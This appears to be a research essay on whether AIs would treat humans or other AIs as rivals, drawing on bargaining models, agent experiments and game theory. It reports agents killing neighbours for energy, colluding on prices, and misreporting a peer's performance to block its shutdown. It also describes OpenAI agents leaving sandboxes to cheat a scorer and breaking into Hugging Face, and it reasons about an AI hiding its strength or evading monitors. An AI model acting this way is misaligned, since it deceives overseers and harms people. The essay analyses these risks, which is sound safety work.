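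AIs that depend completely on human repair cannot wipe out humanity in this model. If they harmed people enough to shrink the human population, the next failures would reduce their own numbers too. AIs that can repair themselves are less constrained. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred. Early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to grow, which increased the repair it could offer.

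### What people could bargain for

Lo and Zhao study which AIs multiply. Mohseni studies what an AI that cares nothing for people would agree to give them, and asks when exchange can produce mutualism, a relationship that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide, including land, energy and materials. With human help, the AI produces one unit of whatever it wants from each unit of resources it keeps. Without help, it produces only a fraction θ as much, so θ measures its independence. If θ is 0.5, the AI could produce 50 units on its own by using all 100 units of resources. A deal is worth making for the AI only if it keeps more than 50 units, which leaves people fewer than 50. For any θ, the AI will never leave people a larger share than 1 − θ.

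The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit. If the AI becomes a thousand times more productive, it produces a thousand times more with or without the deal, so the comparison comes out the same.

Before AI, people had all 100 units. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, people need only 20 units to be as well off as they were. Exchange can therefore keep them at their former level only while θ is below 0.8, assuming the work they do for the AI does not need a larger share. If it took 30 units to sustain the engineers, power stations and institutions that the AI relies on, θ would have to stay below 0.7.

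At θ = 0.95, the AI can produce 95 units alone and will give up fewer than 5 in exchange for help. Even if resources become five times as productive, 5 units are worth only as much as 25 were before. The AI would have to make resources more than 20 times as productive for exchange to be enough. The argument that people will always have a comparative advantage at something shows only that θ is below 1, which is a weaker condition.

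People may not get a good deal even when one exists. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and without a deal people could be worse off than before AI, for instance because an AI outbid them for land. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power and people needed only 5 units to keep working, they might get just 5, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni calculated the outcome for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining delivered one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

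In the model, owning the chips matters because it lets people impose losses on the AI if the two sides fail to agree. It does not lower θ, which describes what an AI could do with all the resources and no human help. If θ is 0.95, the AI could produce 95 units alone out of the 100 it could produce with people. If people could destroy or withhold 30 of those 95, the AI would be left with 65, so it would accept deals that leave people up to 35. If people could shut it down completely, it would accept almost any deal. The present situation is close to this, so holding the chips may protect people for some time after AIs stop needing their labour.

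If an AI cooperates only because people could switch it off, Mohseni doesn't count the arrangement as mutualism, since the AI would do better without people. The threat also gives the AI a reason to want people to lose control of the switch. The threat weakens if the AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do. A loss of 30 units matters much less to an AI that can produce 3,000.

Several of Mohseni's assumptions are disputable. He assumes that θ will rise as AI becomes more capable, which would require AIs to do all the work that people do and robots to make and repair their machines. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, θ may never get near 1. An AI that no longer needs people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing, but he thinks an AI with an open-ended goal is unlikely to leave them alone if it could use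 their resources. Once people can no longer trade with the AI or threaten it, they will keep what they need only if it cares about them.

### When AIs bid against one another

Rivalry among AIs can help people if the AIs have to compete for human cooperation. Mohseni considers two or more AIs that each want to work with the human population, which can work with only one of them. If θ is 0.5 and one AI offers people 20 units out of 100, another can gain by offering 30, and the first can then offer 40. Bidding stops at 50, where the winner produces no more than it would alone. In general, competition can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ.

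The table shows the highest share people could win and what that share would be worth to them if AI made their resources five times as productive.

| Independence of the AIs (θ) | Highest share people could win | Value compared with what people had before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Two and a half times as much |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | The same |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | Half |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | A quarter |

Competition makes the most difference when AIs need people but could bargain hard. At θ = 0.5, a single AI with nearly all the bargaining power might pay 5 units, while two competing AIs would pay up to 50. At θ = 0.95, two AIs would pay no more than 5, however fiercely they competed. Rivalry among AIs benefits people only in proportion to what people can still contribute, because having rivals does not make an AI need them.

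The bidding also requires the AIs to act separately. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several models under one developer, might bargain as one party. If a single lineage displaced the others, people would lose the benefit of competition even if there were more AIs than ever.

### Which people keep their leverage

Suppose an AI needs engineers, and two countries have equally good ones. If one country asks for 10 units, the other can ask for 9. They undercut each other until each asks only for as much as it would have without a deal, however badly the AI needs engineers. Mohseni concludes that dependence gives leverage only to a supplier the AI cannot replace, or to a group of suppliers that refuse to undercut one another.

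Today's owners of compute differ in how easily they can be replaced. If Amazon stopped renting chips to a developer, the developer could try Google or Oracle, so each of the five large cloud companies has less leverage than they would have together. TSMC is much harder to replace. Most people own no chips and do work that many others can do, so in this model they have little leverage of their own.

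Mohseni also calculated an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI cannot do without. This group stayed better off than before AI until θ reached about 0.92, although the AI put no weight on human welfare. Even at θ = 0.5, the other 95 per cent stayed better off than before only if the AI put a weight of at least 0.81 on human welfare, on a scale where 1 means that it cares about nothing else. This result depends on his assumption that the majority would have less bargaining power and lose more in a conflict. When he gave them the same bargaining power and losses as the small group, they stayed better off at θ = 0.5 even if the AI put no weight on human welfare.

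## What do AI agents do when a shared resource runs short?

Mohseni defined the AIs in his bargaining model to always do what best serves their goal. Researchers can also give real language models a scarce resource to share and record what they do. Each model acts as an agent that reads a description of its situation, picks an action, learns the result and picks again.

### More agents than places

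Electric cars that each run their own AI might one day compete for a few charging points with no way to consult one another. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this kind of problem with seven agents and between one and six places. In each round, every agent either tried for a place or held back, and the system overloaded if more agents tried than there were places. An agent gained a point if it tried and the system did not overload, or if it held back and the system did. Otherwise it lost a point.

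The seven agents ran six language models of 124 million to 410 million parameters, all smaller than the Qwen model that Hintze used. Each model read a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number, without reasoning in words. Johnson's program then turned the prediction into a probability of trying. Some agents (followers) tended to act on the prediction, and others (anti-followers) tended to do the opposite.

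Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent decided at random whether to try for a place, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. The second used identical models that learned over time how far to follow the prediction. The third mixed different models that did not learn, and the fourth mixed different models that did. The fifth added groups to the fourth, and agents stayed in a group or left it depending on how well they did there and how similar their dispositions were.

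When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the random population overloaded the system least. Mixed models that learned overloaded it much more often, and forming groups reduced the overloads but did not eliminate them. Identical models that learned did worst, so diversity was not the main cause. Identical learners can all make the same choice, and if all seven try at once they overload any system with six places or fewer. Forming groups split the agents up, usually into two groups of three and one agent on its own, and a group of three fits into three places.

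When there were plenty of places, the ranking reversed, and mixed models that learned almost never overloaded. Grouping then made results slightly worse because it kept demand too uneven to use the extra room. In a larger test with 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points with six places and raised it by about 9 with ten.

Johnson gave the random population the right probability from the start, an advantage that real devices might lack. The other agents knew neither the number of places nor the number of agents. With one place and seven agents, the random population's rule overloads the system in about 26 per cent of rounds, while the agents that formed groups overloaded it in 91.5 per cent.

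Johnson also stresses that some agents profited while the system failed. When the resource had only one place, the followers in the grouped population scored in 84 per cent of rounds. But in an overloaded round the points go to agents that held back, so the followers earned most of those points by going without the place. Johnson programmed the groups, and he leaves open whether agents would form them on their own.

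Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tried the game with larger commercial models, which were told the number of players and places and gave reasons for their choices. Economists call the game the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. With four agents and two places, the smaller models overloaded the bar in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and the larger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 72.5 per cent. Four people deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent of rounds, since three or more heads come up in five of the 16 possible results.

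The comparison between large and small models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities Mori and Johnson assigned to the agents. These personalities had a large effect. With three agents and one place at the bar, agents told they were cautious overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds, while optimistic agents did so in 89 per cent.

Tossing a coin works well here because each agent's toss is independent of the others. If the bar was quiet last night, every agent that expects another quiet night will go, and the bar will be full. Agents that reason alike interfere with one another more than agents that choose at random, even though none of them means harm. The ecological idea of a niche would not capture this overlap, because it lies in how the agents choose and not in what they need. Mori and Johnson did not tell the agents that the other players were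 AIs.

### Agents that can starve

Johnson's agents could crowd one another out but could not attack. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested agents that could do both. It adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami did not tell their agents to survive, but each one spent energy on every step, gained 50 units when it reached an energy source, and died when it ran out. An agent could also give energy to a neighbour, spend 150 units to create a new agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

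When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. In longer runs with up to 60 agents, Masumori and Ikegami saw attacks only from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o also shared a lot.

They then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared with the standard instructions, and with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

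| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

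One agent warned its neighbour: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Killing another agent gave the attacker at most about 20 more steps, since there was nothing to gather afterwards.

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials with one set of instructions and in one of six with the other. The difference is suggestive, but six trials are too few to measure a rate precisely.

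Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that it had been showing a genuine survival instinct and not playing a game. The drop could equally mean that the model was following whatever story its instructions implied. The instructions said that agents die without energy and that an agent can "attack and kill other agents" to get some, which strongly suggests a story about killing to survive. Other wordings, such as "attack" alone, gave similar results but kept the same hint.

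Another test in the same study counts against a steady drive to survive. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that entering the zone would soon kill them. GPT-4o went ahead in a third of the trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead in all of them, although it had killed its neighbour for energy in half of the earlier trials. A model that valued its own survival would be unlikely to do both. Each agent also kept notes only on its last three steps, so it could not watch a rival over a long period or plan against it.

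The design also leaves out human suppliers, who matter most to real AIs at present. No person in this world provides energy or can refuse it, so an agent that needs more must find it on the ground or take it from another agent. The experiment can show that some models will attack a competitor when they have no other option, but not whether they would rather deal with a competitor or a supplier.

### Using up what everyone needs

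In other experiments, agents can harm one another only by taking too much of a shared resource. Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. In GovSim, a 2024 experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents begin to fail. Four copies of one model each managed a different user's electricity supply for 24 rounds. Every round had a day and a night. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night but had only 7.25 kWh left over from the day, which left it 2.75 kWh short. Together, the four users needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve, which could hold 60 kWh and started with 30. The reserve renewed itself fastest when it was half full and not at all when it was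 empty.

Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going, with a warning that heavy use could leave less in the reserve for everyone later. It had no instructions to preserve the reserve or cooperate. Agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

The table shows the results when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed how fast the reserve renewed. Each percentage is how far the reserve was, on average, below its most productive level.

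| Most the reserve could regain in a day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents kept the reserve in good condition as long as renewal could cover the 11 kWh. At the slowest rate of renewal, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to take electricity from the ordinary grid, more than nine-tenths of it in the second half of the run.

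The agents could easily have avoided this. At the start, the reserve lost about 1.8 kWh a night, so each agent needed to save a little under half a kWh of its ten. They could switch off part of their demand for this purpose.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish agents would do if they planned ahead. Agents that valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before it would have preserved the reserve, while those that valued it at 90 per cent would have drained it, much as the models did. This suggests that the models were more short-sighted than selfish, though the experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renewed itself or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort greatly reduced Gemini's shortfall but did not help the other two models.

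Each run used copies of a single model, so the agents harmed only copies of themselves. They still did not act as one party, because each had a different user to supply and they had no way to reach an agreement. But the shortage existed only in the text the models read, so when the reserve ran out, the agents kept running and only the figures in their next description changed. A real shortage of compute would stop some copies from running.

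The number of agents matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs, some for users who wanted a selfish assistant and some for users who wanted a public-spirited one. In one game, the players share a resource such as a forest. If everyone logs with restraint, they cut half the trees and the forest grows back before the next round, but if everyone logs intensively, they cut all the trees and the forest never recovers.

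Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared earnings and tended to copy whoever had done better. On a scale from 0 per cent for the worst possible result to 100 per cent for the best, the forest game ended at 91 per cent with groups of four. With groups of 64 it ended at 15 per cent, and 81 per cent of users had chosen selfish assistants. Two other games, one about paying for a shared benefit and one about preventing a disaster, also had much worse results in large groups.

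A likely reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than anyone else, so others imitate them. If half of all users are cooperators, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only cooperators, while a group of 64 almost never will.

The simulation complicates the hopeful comparison with domestication. People did all the selecting but still ended up mostly with selfish assistants, because each person considered only their own earnings. The assistants were selfish on their users' behalf, though, as their users had asked. Willis and colleagues treat their results as a warning about risks rather than a forecast, since habit, brands and the cost of switching also influence real users.

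Outside the laboratory, crawlers, the programs AI developers use to collect training data, have sent so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down. The crawlers' operators were competing for data, but the outages harmed the websites and their users.

### Undercutting and fixing prices

Early experiments with language models had them compete for customers, as firms do. In *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ran two restaurants in an imaginary town. Fifty simulated customers, also run by GPT-4, chose between the restaurants every day for 15 days. Each manager could see its competitor's menu, reviews and customer numbers.

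In every run, the managers imitated each other. They also tried to stand out, for instance by building a reputation for a few signature dishes. A popular restaurant tended to become more popular, because its good reviews drew more customers. The effect was weaker when customers chose in groups, such as families who had to agree on a restaurant. The managers could hire chefs, change menus and advertise, but the simulation gave them no way to attack each other.

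Competing agents may undercut one another or hold back, depending partly on how far ahead their instructions tell them to look. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents based on Gemini Pro each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. When told to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore later ones, they settled at the Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

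Suppose the price is 100 dollars minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs 10 dollars to make. If two producers each make 30 units, the price is 40 dollars and each earns 900 dollars. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If both cut back to 22.5 units, the price rises to 55 dollars and each earns about 1,012 dollars, but each could then earn more by producing more.

Other agents have reached the more profitable arrangement. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents based on language models charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. The same year, Ryan Lin and colleagues reported that agents selling several products divided the market among themselves. Each concentrated on different goods, reducing the overlap between them much as the specialist programs in Avida did.

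In these markets, the agents could gain most by cooperating with their closest competitors, and they did so at customers' expense. They were again following assigned roles, seeking profit because they had been told to run a business.

### Do AIs favour other AIs?

None of these experiments tested whether an AI would rather harm another AI or a person, but other work comes closer. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues reported that language models choosing between items such as products or scientific papers preferred those described by a language model to those described by a person. Human judges had a weaker preference for the AI's descriptions, so better writing probably does not explain all of the models' preference. If companies use AIs to choose suppliers or applicants, this bias would favour people and firms that use AI. However, it is a bias towards a style of writing and need not involve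 loyalty to the author.

Also in 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had models play a game in which players contribute to a common fund. They told some models that the other players were AI agents and others that they were playing against themselves. Models told they were playing against themselves sometimes cooperated more and sometimes less. If models simply sided with their own kind, they should have consistently contributed more when told this.

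In 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that several leading models acted, without being asked, to protect another model from being shut down. Some misreported how well the other model had performed, and some interfered with the shutdown. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model may put another model's survival ahead of what people have asked it to do. The behavior could reflect something like solidarity, or only a general reluctance to help destroy something that the model's training data often presents as a character. The protected model was not competing with its protector, so the study did not test what either would do if there were enough chips for only one of them.

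### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Lo and Zhao cite the largest of these cases of cooperation, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents helped break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board over several days.

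The agents, about 1,200 of them, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. They shared tools and findings and split large problems into small ones. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many believed that their own problems were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution, and this led to the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get it past the scorer.

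Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Other agents wrote of sacrificing themselves for the "swarm". But at least one agent refused to join after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

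The agents' motives for cooperating are less certain than the scale of their cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who carried out the investigation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. This was far too little time to read the records themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

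The agents treated one another as peers and the scorer as an obstacle, and they harmed two companies run by people. This is some evidence that AIs can end up on one side and humans on the other without either having planned it. But the agents had little reason to be rivals. One developer ran them all in the same evaluation, where they faced the same obstacle. Each had its own problem to solve, so one agent's success did not prevent another's. An agent that shares a working cheat still has it, as with training data. The incident shows how well similar agents can cooperate when they lose little by helping one another. Agents from competing companies that needed the same servers to keep running would have had a reason to keep a working cheat to themselves.

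## Would an AI count other AIs or humans as its main threat?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in an attempt to cheat on a test, although Hugging Face was not competing with them for anything. An AI can therefore have a reason to act against a party that uses none of the resources the AI runs on.

### Three reasons to act against someone

Suppose an AI earns money by translating documents on rented servers and wants to run more copies of itself. Another translation AI bids for the same servers and customers. A bank has no interest in translation, but it owns a data centre that stands idle at night, which the first AI could use to run more copies. The company that rents out the servers has a security team that needs very little compute and owns none, but can stop the AI by closing its account.

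These parties call for different responses. The AI can beat the other translator by doing better work or charging less. It can rent the bank's idle servers or break into them. It can follow the security team's rules, hide from the team or disable the team's controls. Destroying the other translator would not get the AI the bank's servers or free it from the security team's controls.

An AI translator's closest competitor by niche overlap is another AI translator, but niche overlap doesn't measure who owns idle servers or who can close accounts. An AI could see a cloud company that wants its chips back for its own models as a threat for all three reasons, because the company competes for the same chips, owns the servers and can close the AI's account.

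### How states judge a threat

Political scientists ask a similar question about states. According to balance-of-power theory, states form alliances against the strongest state. Walt (1988) argues in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that states ally against the most threatening one. The threat a state poses depends on its power, its distance, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem.

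Walt's notes give figures for the world wars. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, and Germany and Austria had 19.2 per cent. The United States joined Britain and France, although a country that simply opposed the stronger side would have joined Germany. Even after Russia left the war, Germany's opponents had 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together spent about four and a half times as much on defence as Germany. Walt argues that countries opposed Germany because its aggression made it more dangerous than its more powerful opponents.

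Iran's choices after the Second World War show why nearness matters. The United States was the stronger power, but Soviet troops had stayed in Iran after the American and British troops left, and Iran turned to the United States for help. In October 1946 the Shah ordered his prime minister to expel the pro-Soviet Tudeh party from the cabinet, eleven days before the United States announced that it would sell Iran military equipment. Some historians think private encouragement from the American ambassador was decisive, so nearness may not fully explain Iran's choice.

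For an AI in a company's data centre today, Walt's four measures give roughly this comparison:

| Measure | Humans | Another AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Own the chips and the power stations, but think and act slowly | Has similar abilities, but only the compute that people give it |
| Nearness | Can reach the machines and control the accounts | May run on the same network or even the same machine |
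| Ability to attack | Can shut an AI down, delete it or retrain it | Could break into its accounts, sabotage its work or report it to people |
| Intentions | Mostly want useful work, but replace models that misbehave or fall behind | Depend on its goals, which may be hard to discover |

Humans are much more capable of attacking an AI than other AIs are. How threatening humans' intentions are depends on the AI. A misaligned AI that needs to keep running to reach its goal has a great deal to fear from its developers, but an AI that does what they intended and does not mind being replaced has little.

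Walt's theory also suggests that the sides could change. If several AIs all saw humans as the most threatening party, they would have reason to side with one another even if their goals conflicted, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany. If one AI became far more aggressive than the rest, the others would have reason to side with humans against it. Walt tested his theory on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and nobody knows whether AIs would behave like governments. But Walt's four measures of threat are a better guide to danger than niche overlap, which leaves out all of them.

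### The three-way duel

A weak party can sometimes gain from the rivalry of two strong ones. The website Futility Closet (2010) gives a puzzle from a 1971 book by David Silverman, who asked whether it held a lesson for international relations. Red, Black and Gray fight with pistols until only one is left. Red hits his target one time in three, Black two times in three, and Gray every time. They take turns in that order, and anyone may miss on purpose.

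If Red hits Black, Gray kills Red with the next shot. If Red hits Gray, Black has the next shot and wins six times in seven. So Red does best by firing into the air. Black then aims at Gray, because Gray would otherwise kill Black as the more dangerous opponent.

Two times in three, Black hits Gray, and Red has the first shot at Black. Red wins immediately with probability 1/3. With probability 2/9 both miss and they start again. His chance w therefore satisfies w = 1/3 + (2/9)w, which gives 3/7. One time in three, Black misses, Gray kills him, and Red has a single shot at Gray. Red's overall chance is

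2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

or about 40 per cent. Black survives with probability 8/21 (38 per cent) and Gray with probability 2/9 (22 per cent). If Red had aimed at Gray on his first turn, his chance would have been only 31 per cent, and aiming at Black would have cut it to 26 per cent.

If two powerful AIs took the places of Black and Gray, they might concentrate on each other and leave humans alone. But this result depends on several assumptions, three of which Amengual and Toral state in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*: each player wants to be the only survivor, players cannot make pacts, and a player's accuracy is the same whoever the target is. If all three players wanted only to survive and did not mind who else did, they could fire into the air for ever.

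Pacts could also change the result. According to *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, all three players holding fire is never a Nash equilibrium. But in versions with simultaneous shooting, an agreement to hold fire can be stable if the players can cooperate.

Strong players can work together without an agreement. Game theorists have studied a version of the three-way duel in which the players hit 80, 90 and 100 per cent of their shots, the weakest shoots last, and the game ends without a winner if all three hold their fire in a row. If the two stronger players aim at each other, the weakest survives 81 per cent of the time and the strongest 2 per cent. In another equilibrium, the two stronger players start by holding their fire, which forces the weakest to shoot at one of them. The strongest then survives 75 per cent of the time and the weakest 8 per cent.

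The weakest player must also be good enough to beat whoever is left. If Red hit only one shot in 20, Black and Gray would still aim at each other, but Red would survive only about 6.5 per cent of the time. He would be safe for a round or two, then face the winner with little chance of hitting him.

The result holds up better when the order of shooting changes. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a version that picks the next shooter at random, with hit rates of 80, 60 and 40 per cent. The weakest player then does better by shooting at the strongest than by missing on purpose. He wins 37 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the middle player and 30 per cent for the strongest. But when Amengual and Toral calculated the outcomes for every possible trio from a large population under this rule, the most accurate players won most often overall.

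### When the weakest can disarm the others

Unlike Red, humans can switch AIs off. Suppose Red has a button instead of a pistol. On his turn he chooses one opponent, and the button eliminates that opponent nine times in ten.

Suppose all three players are alive and it is Gray's turn. If Gray shoots Black, Red shoots next, and Gray survives one time in ten. If Gray shoots Red, Black shoots next, and Gray survives one time in three. Gray therefore shoots Red. Black can work this out, so he does not shoot on his own turn and lets Gray shoot Red.

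Red's best move is now to press the button against Gray immediately. It usually works, but Black then has the first shot at Red. Red survives only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when he had the poor pistol, while Black survives 69 per cent of the time. The better weapon has made Red worse off because the others can no longer safely leave him until last.

If the button stopped both opponents at once, the order of turns would matter even more. Red would win 90 per cent of the time if he moved first. If he moved last, Black would hold his fire, Gray would shoot Red, and Red would never get to press the button.

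So humans cannot expect two powerful AIs to overlook them while the switch works. If humans lost it, AIs might ignore them for a while, but humans would be in the position of Red when he hits one shot in 20. The comparison is harsher than reality in one respect, because Red wants to eliminate both his opponents, whereas people mostly use the switch on AIs that misbehave or that they no longer need. Unlike Black and Gray, a real AI can often lower its risk by behaving well.

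Real AIs may also be able to hide their strength, which the players in the puzzle cannot do. In the duel, being the best shot is dangerous only if the others know it. In an essay on war between AGIs, A. Nobody imagines a victorious AGI that reports its successes as routine, so that humans do not shut it down and surviving rivals do not attack first. The essay offers no evidence that this would happen, but the AGI would have a real incentive to do it. In Ferguson's random-order version of the duel, if the players choose their accuracies in turn, the last to choose picks one just below 50 per cent. This makes him the worst shot of the three but gives him the best chance of winning, 5/12.

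### Whom would it pay to rob?

A party that holds what an AI wants is a target, whether or not it is dangerous. If two attacks would take the same resources, the better target is the one with the higher expected gain, which is the value of its holdings times the chance of success.

Suppose two AIs and humans share 100 units of compute, and the AIs have equal shares. Either AI can try to take all of the humans' compute, with a 5 per cent chance of success, or all of the other AI's, with a 50 per cent chance.

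| Humans hold | Each AI holds | Expected gain from robbing humans | Expected gain from robbing the other AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 83.3 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 70 | 15 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

An AI can expect to gain more by robbing humans than by robbing a rival until humans' holding falls to about 83 units. If h is what humans hold, the two expected gains are equal when h = 10 × (100 − h)/2, which gives h = 83.3. Humans are always harder to rob, but at first they hold so much more that a small chance of robbing them is worth more than a good chance of robbing a rival.

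If AIs become more capable relative to humans, robbing humans gets easier. The point at which the other AI becomes the better target then moves down:

| How many times as easy the other AI is to rob | Humans are the better target while they hold more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83 |
| 5 | 71 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 33 |

As AIs grow more powerful, humans may hold less, which makes them a less attractive target, but what they still hold becomes easier to take. Suppose humans are down to 70 of 100 units and two AIs hold 15 each. An AI's chance of robbing humans has risen from 5 to 25 per cent, and its chance of robbing the other AI is 50 per cent. Its expected gain is 17.5 units from humans and 7.5 from the other AI, so humans are still the better target. The number of AIs also matters, because each rival holds less when there are more of them. If ten AIs share what humans do not hold, and rivals are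 still ten times as easy to rob as humans, humans are the better target as long as they hold more than 50 units.

The calculation treats humans as one owner with one security system, but a few companies own most of the chips and many others own the rest. If 18 companies held 5 units each, an AI that tried to break into one of them would expect to gain only 0.25 units, compared with 2.5 from trying to break into a rival AI with 5 units. Companies differ in how well they protect themselves, though, and some may be easier to break into than any AI.

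Equal cost is also a strong assumption, because an AI that needs people's help would lose that help if it robbed them. Suppose an AI holds 5 units and could produce only half as much without people (θ = 0.5). If it tries to rob humans who hold 90 units, it will have 9.5 units on average. But if people stop helping it whether or not it succeeds, those 9.5 units will produce only as much as 4.75 did before, which is less than its original 5 units did. Robbing the other AI would leave it with 7.5 units on average, and it would keep people's help if they tolerated the theft.

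Humans probably would not tolerate an AI taking a rival AI's compute today, because the servers the rival runs on belong to a company. An AI could take compute from other AIs rather than from humans only if AIs came to own some.

### The case for humans as the main threat

The simplest argument that an AI should fear humans most is that they can stop it. They can cut the power, delete every copy, or retrain the model so that it no longer pursues its goal. For some AIs, retraining would be as bad as deletion. If people retrained a theorem-proving AI to sell shoes, it would keep running but no longer prove theorems.

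Each AI in a group of 20 might have different enemies among the other 19, but the people running them could shut down all 20.

According to A. Nobody, humans are a threat to an AGI because they can always build new rivals, so an AGI that had defeated every other would be safe only if it removed humans too. In this scenario, the AGI slowly gains control of infrastructure and supply chains until it is strong enough to remove them.

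The argument that humans threaten an AGI because they could build new AIs depends on those AIs being threats themselves. It also applies only while humans are the ones who build AIs. Once AIs could design and train their successors, any of them could create new rivals, and by the same reasoning an AGI would have reason to worry about other AIs at least as much as about humans.

Extermination is also a very wasteful way to prevent new rivals. An AGI powerful enough to defeat all of humanity could probably guard the few factories that make advanced chips, or monitor large data centres, instead. If it still depended on people to maintain its machines, killing them would also harm it. The step from "humans could build a rival" to "humans must die" is one of the weakest in the essay's argument.

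### The case for other AIs as the main threat

The opposite argument is that only another AI can match an AI's speed and ability. If an AI broke into a server, a human guard might need several minutes to read the alert and decide what to do, while an AI guard could respond in seconds. An AI can also gain strength much faster than people can by running more copies of itself when it gets more chips.

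A. Nobody argues that an early campaign against humans would leave an AGI vulnerable to its rivals. This argument is more about the order of attack than about who is dangerous in the long run, and it assumes that rivals are already looking for a chance to attack.

The argument leaves out intent. In Walt's theory, a strong neighbour that means no harm is not much of a threat. Two copies of a model that both want a theorem proved are equally capable, but neither has reason to fear the other. Two AIs with different goals may not be enemies either, if each can pursue its own without getting in the other's way. To conclude that other AIs are the main threat, one has to show that they are willing to attack as well as able to.

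Companies already use some AI models to monitor others, and a misaligned AI that tried to take over a data centre would probably have to get past such monitors. Its most capable opponent might then be another AI working for people. If a monitor reported the misaligned AI and people shut it down, the threat to it would have come from humans and AIs together.

### Is there a natural line between AIs and humans?

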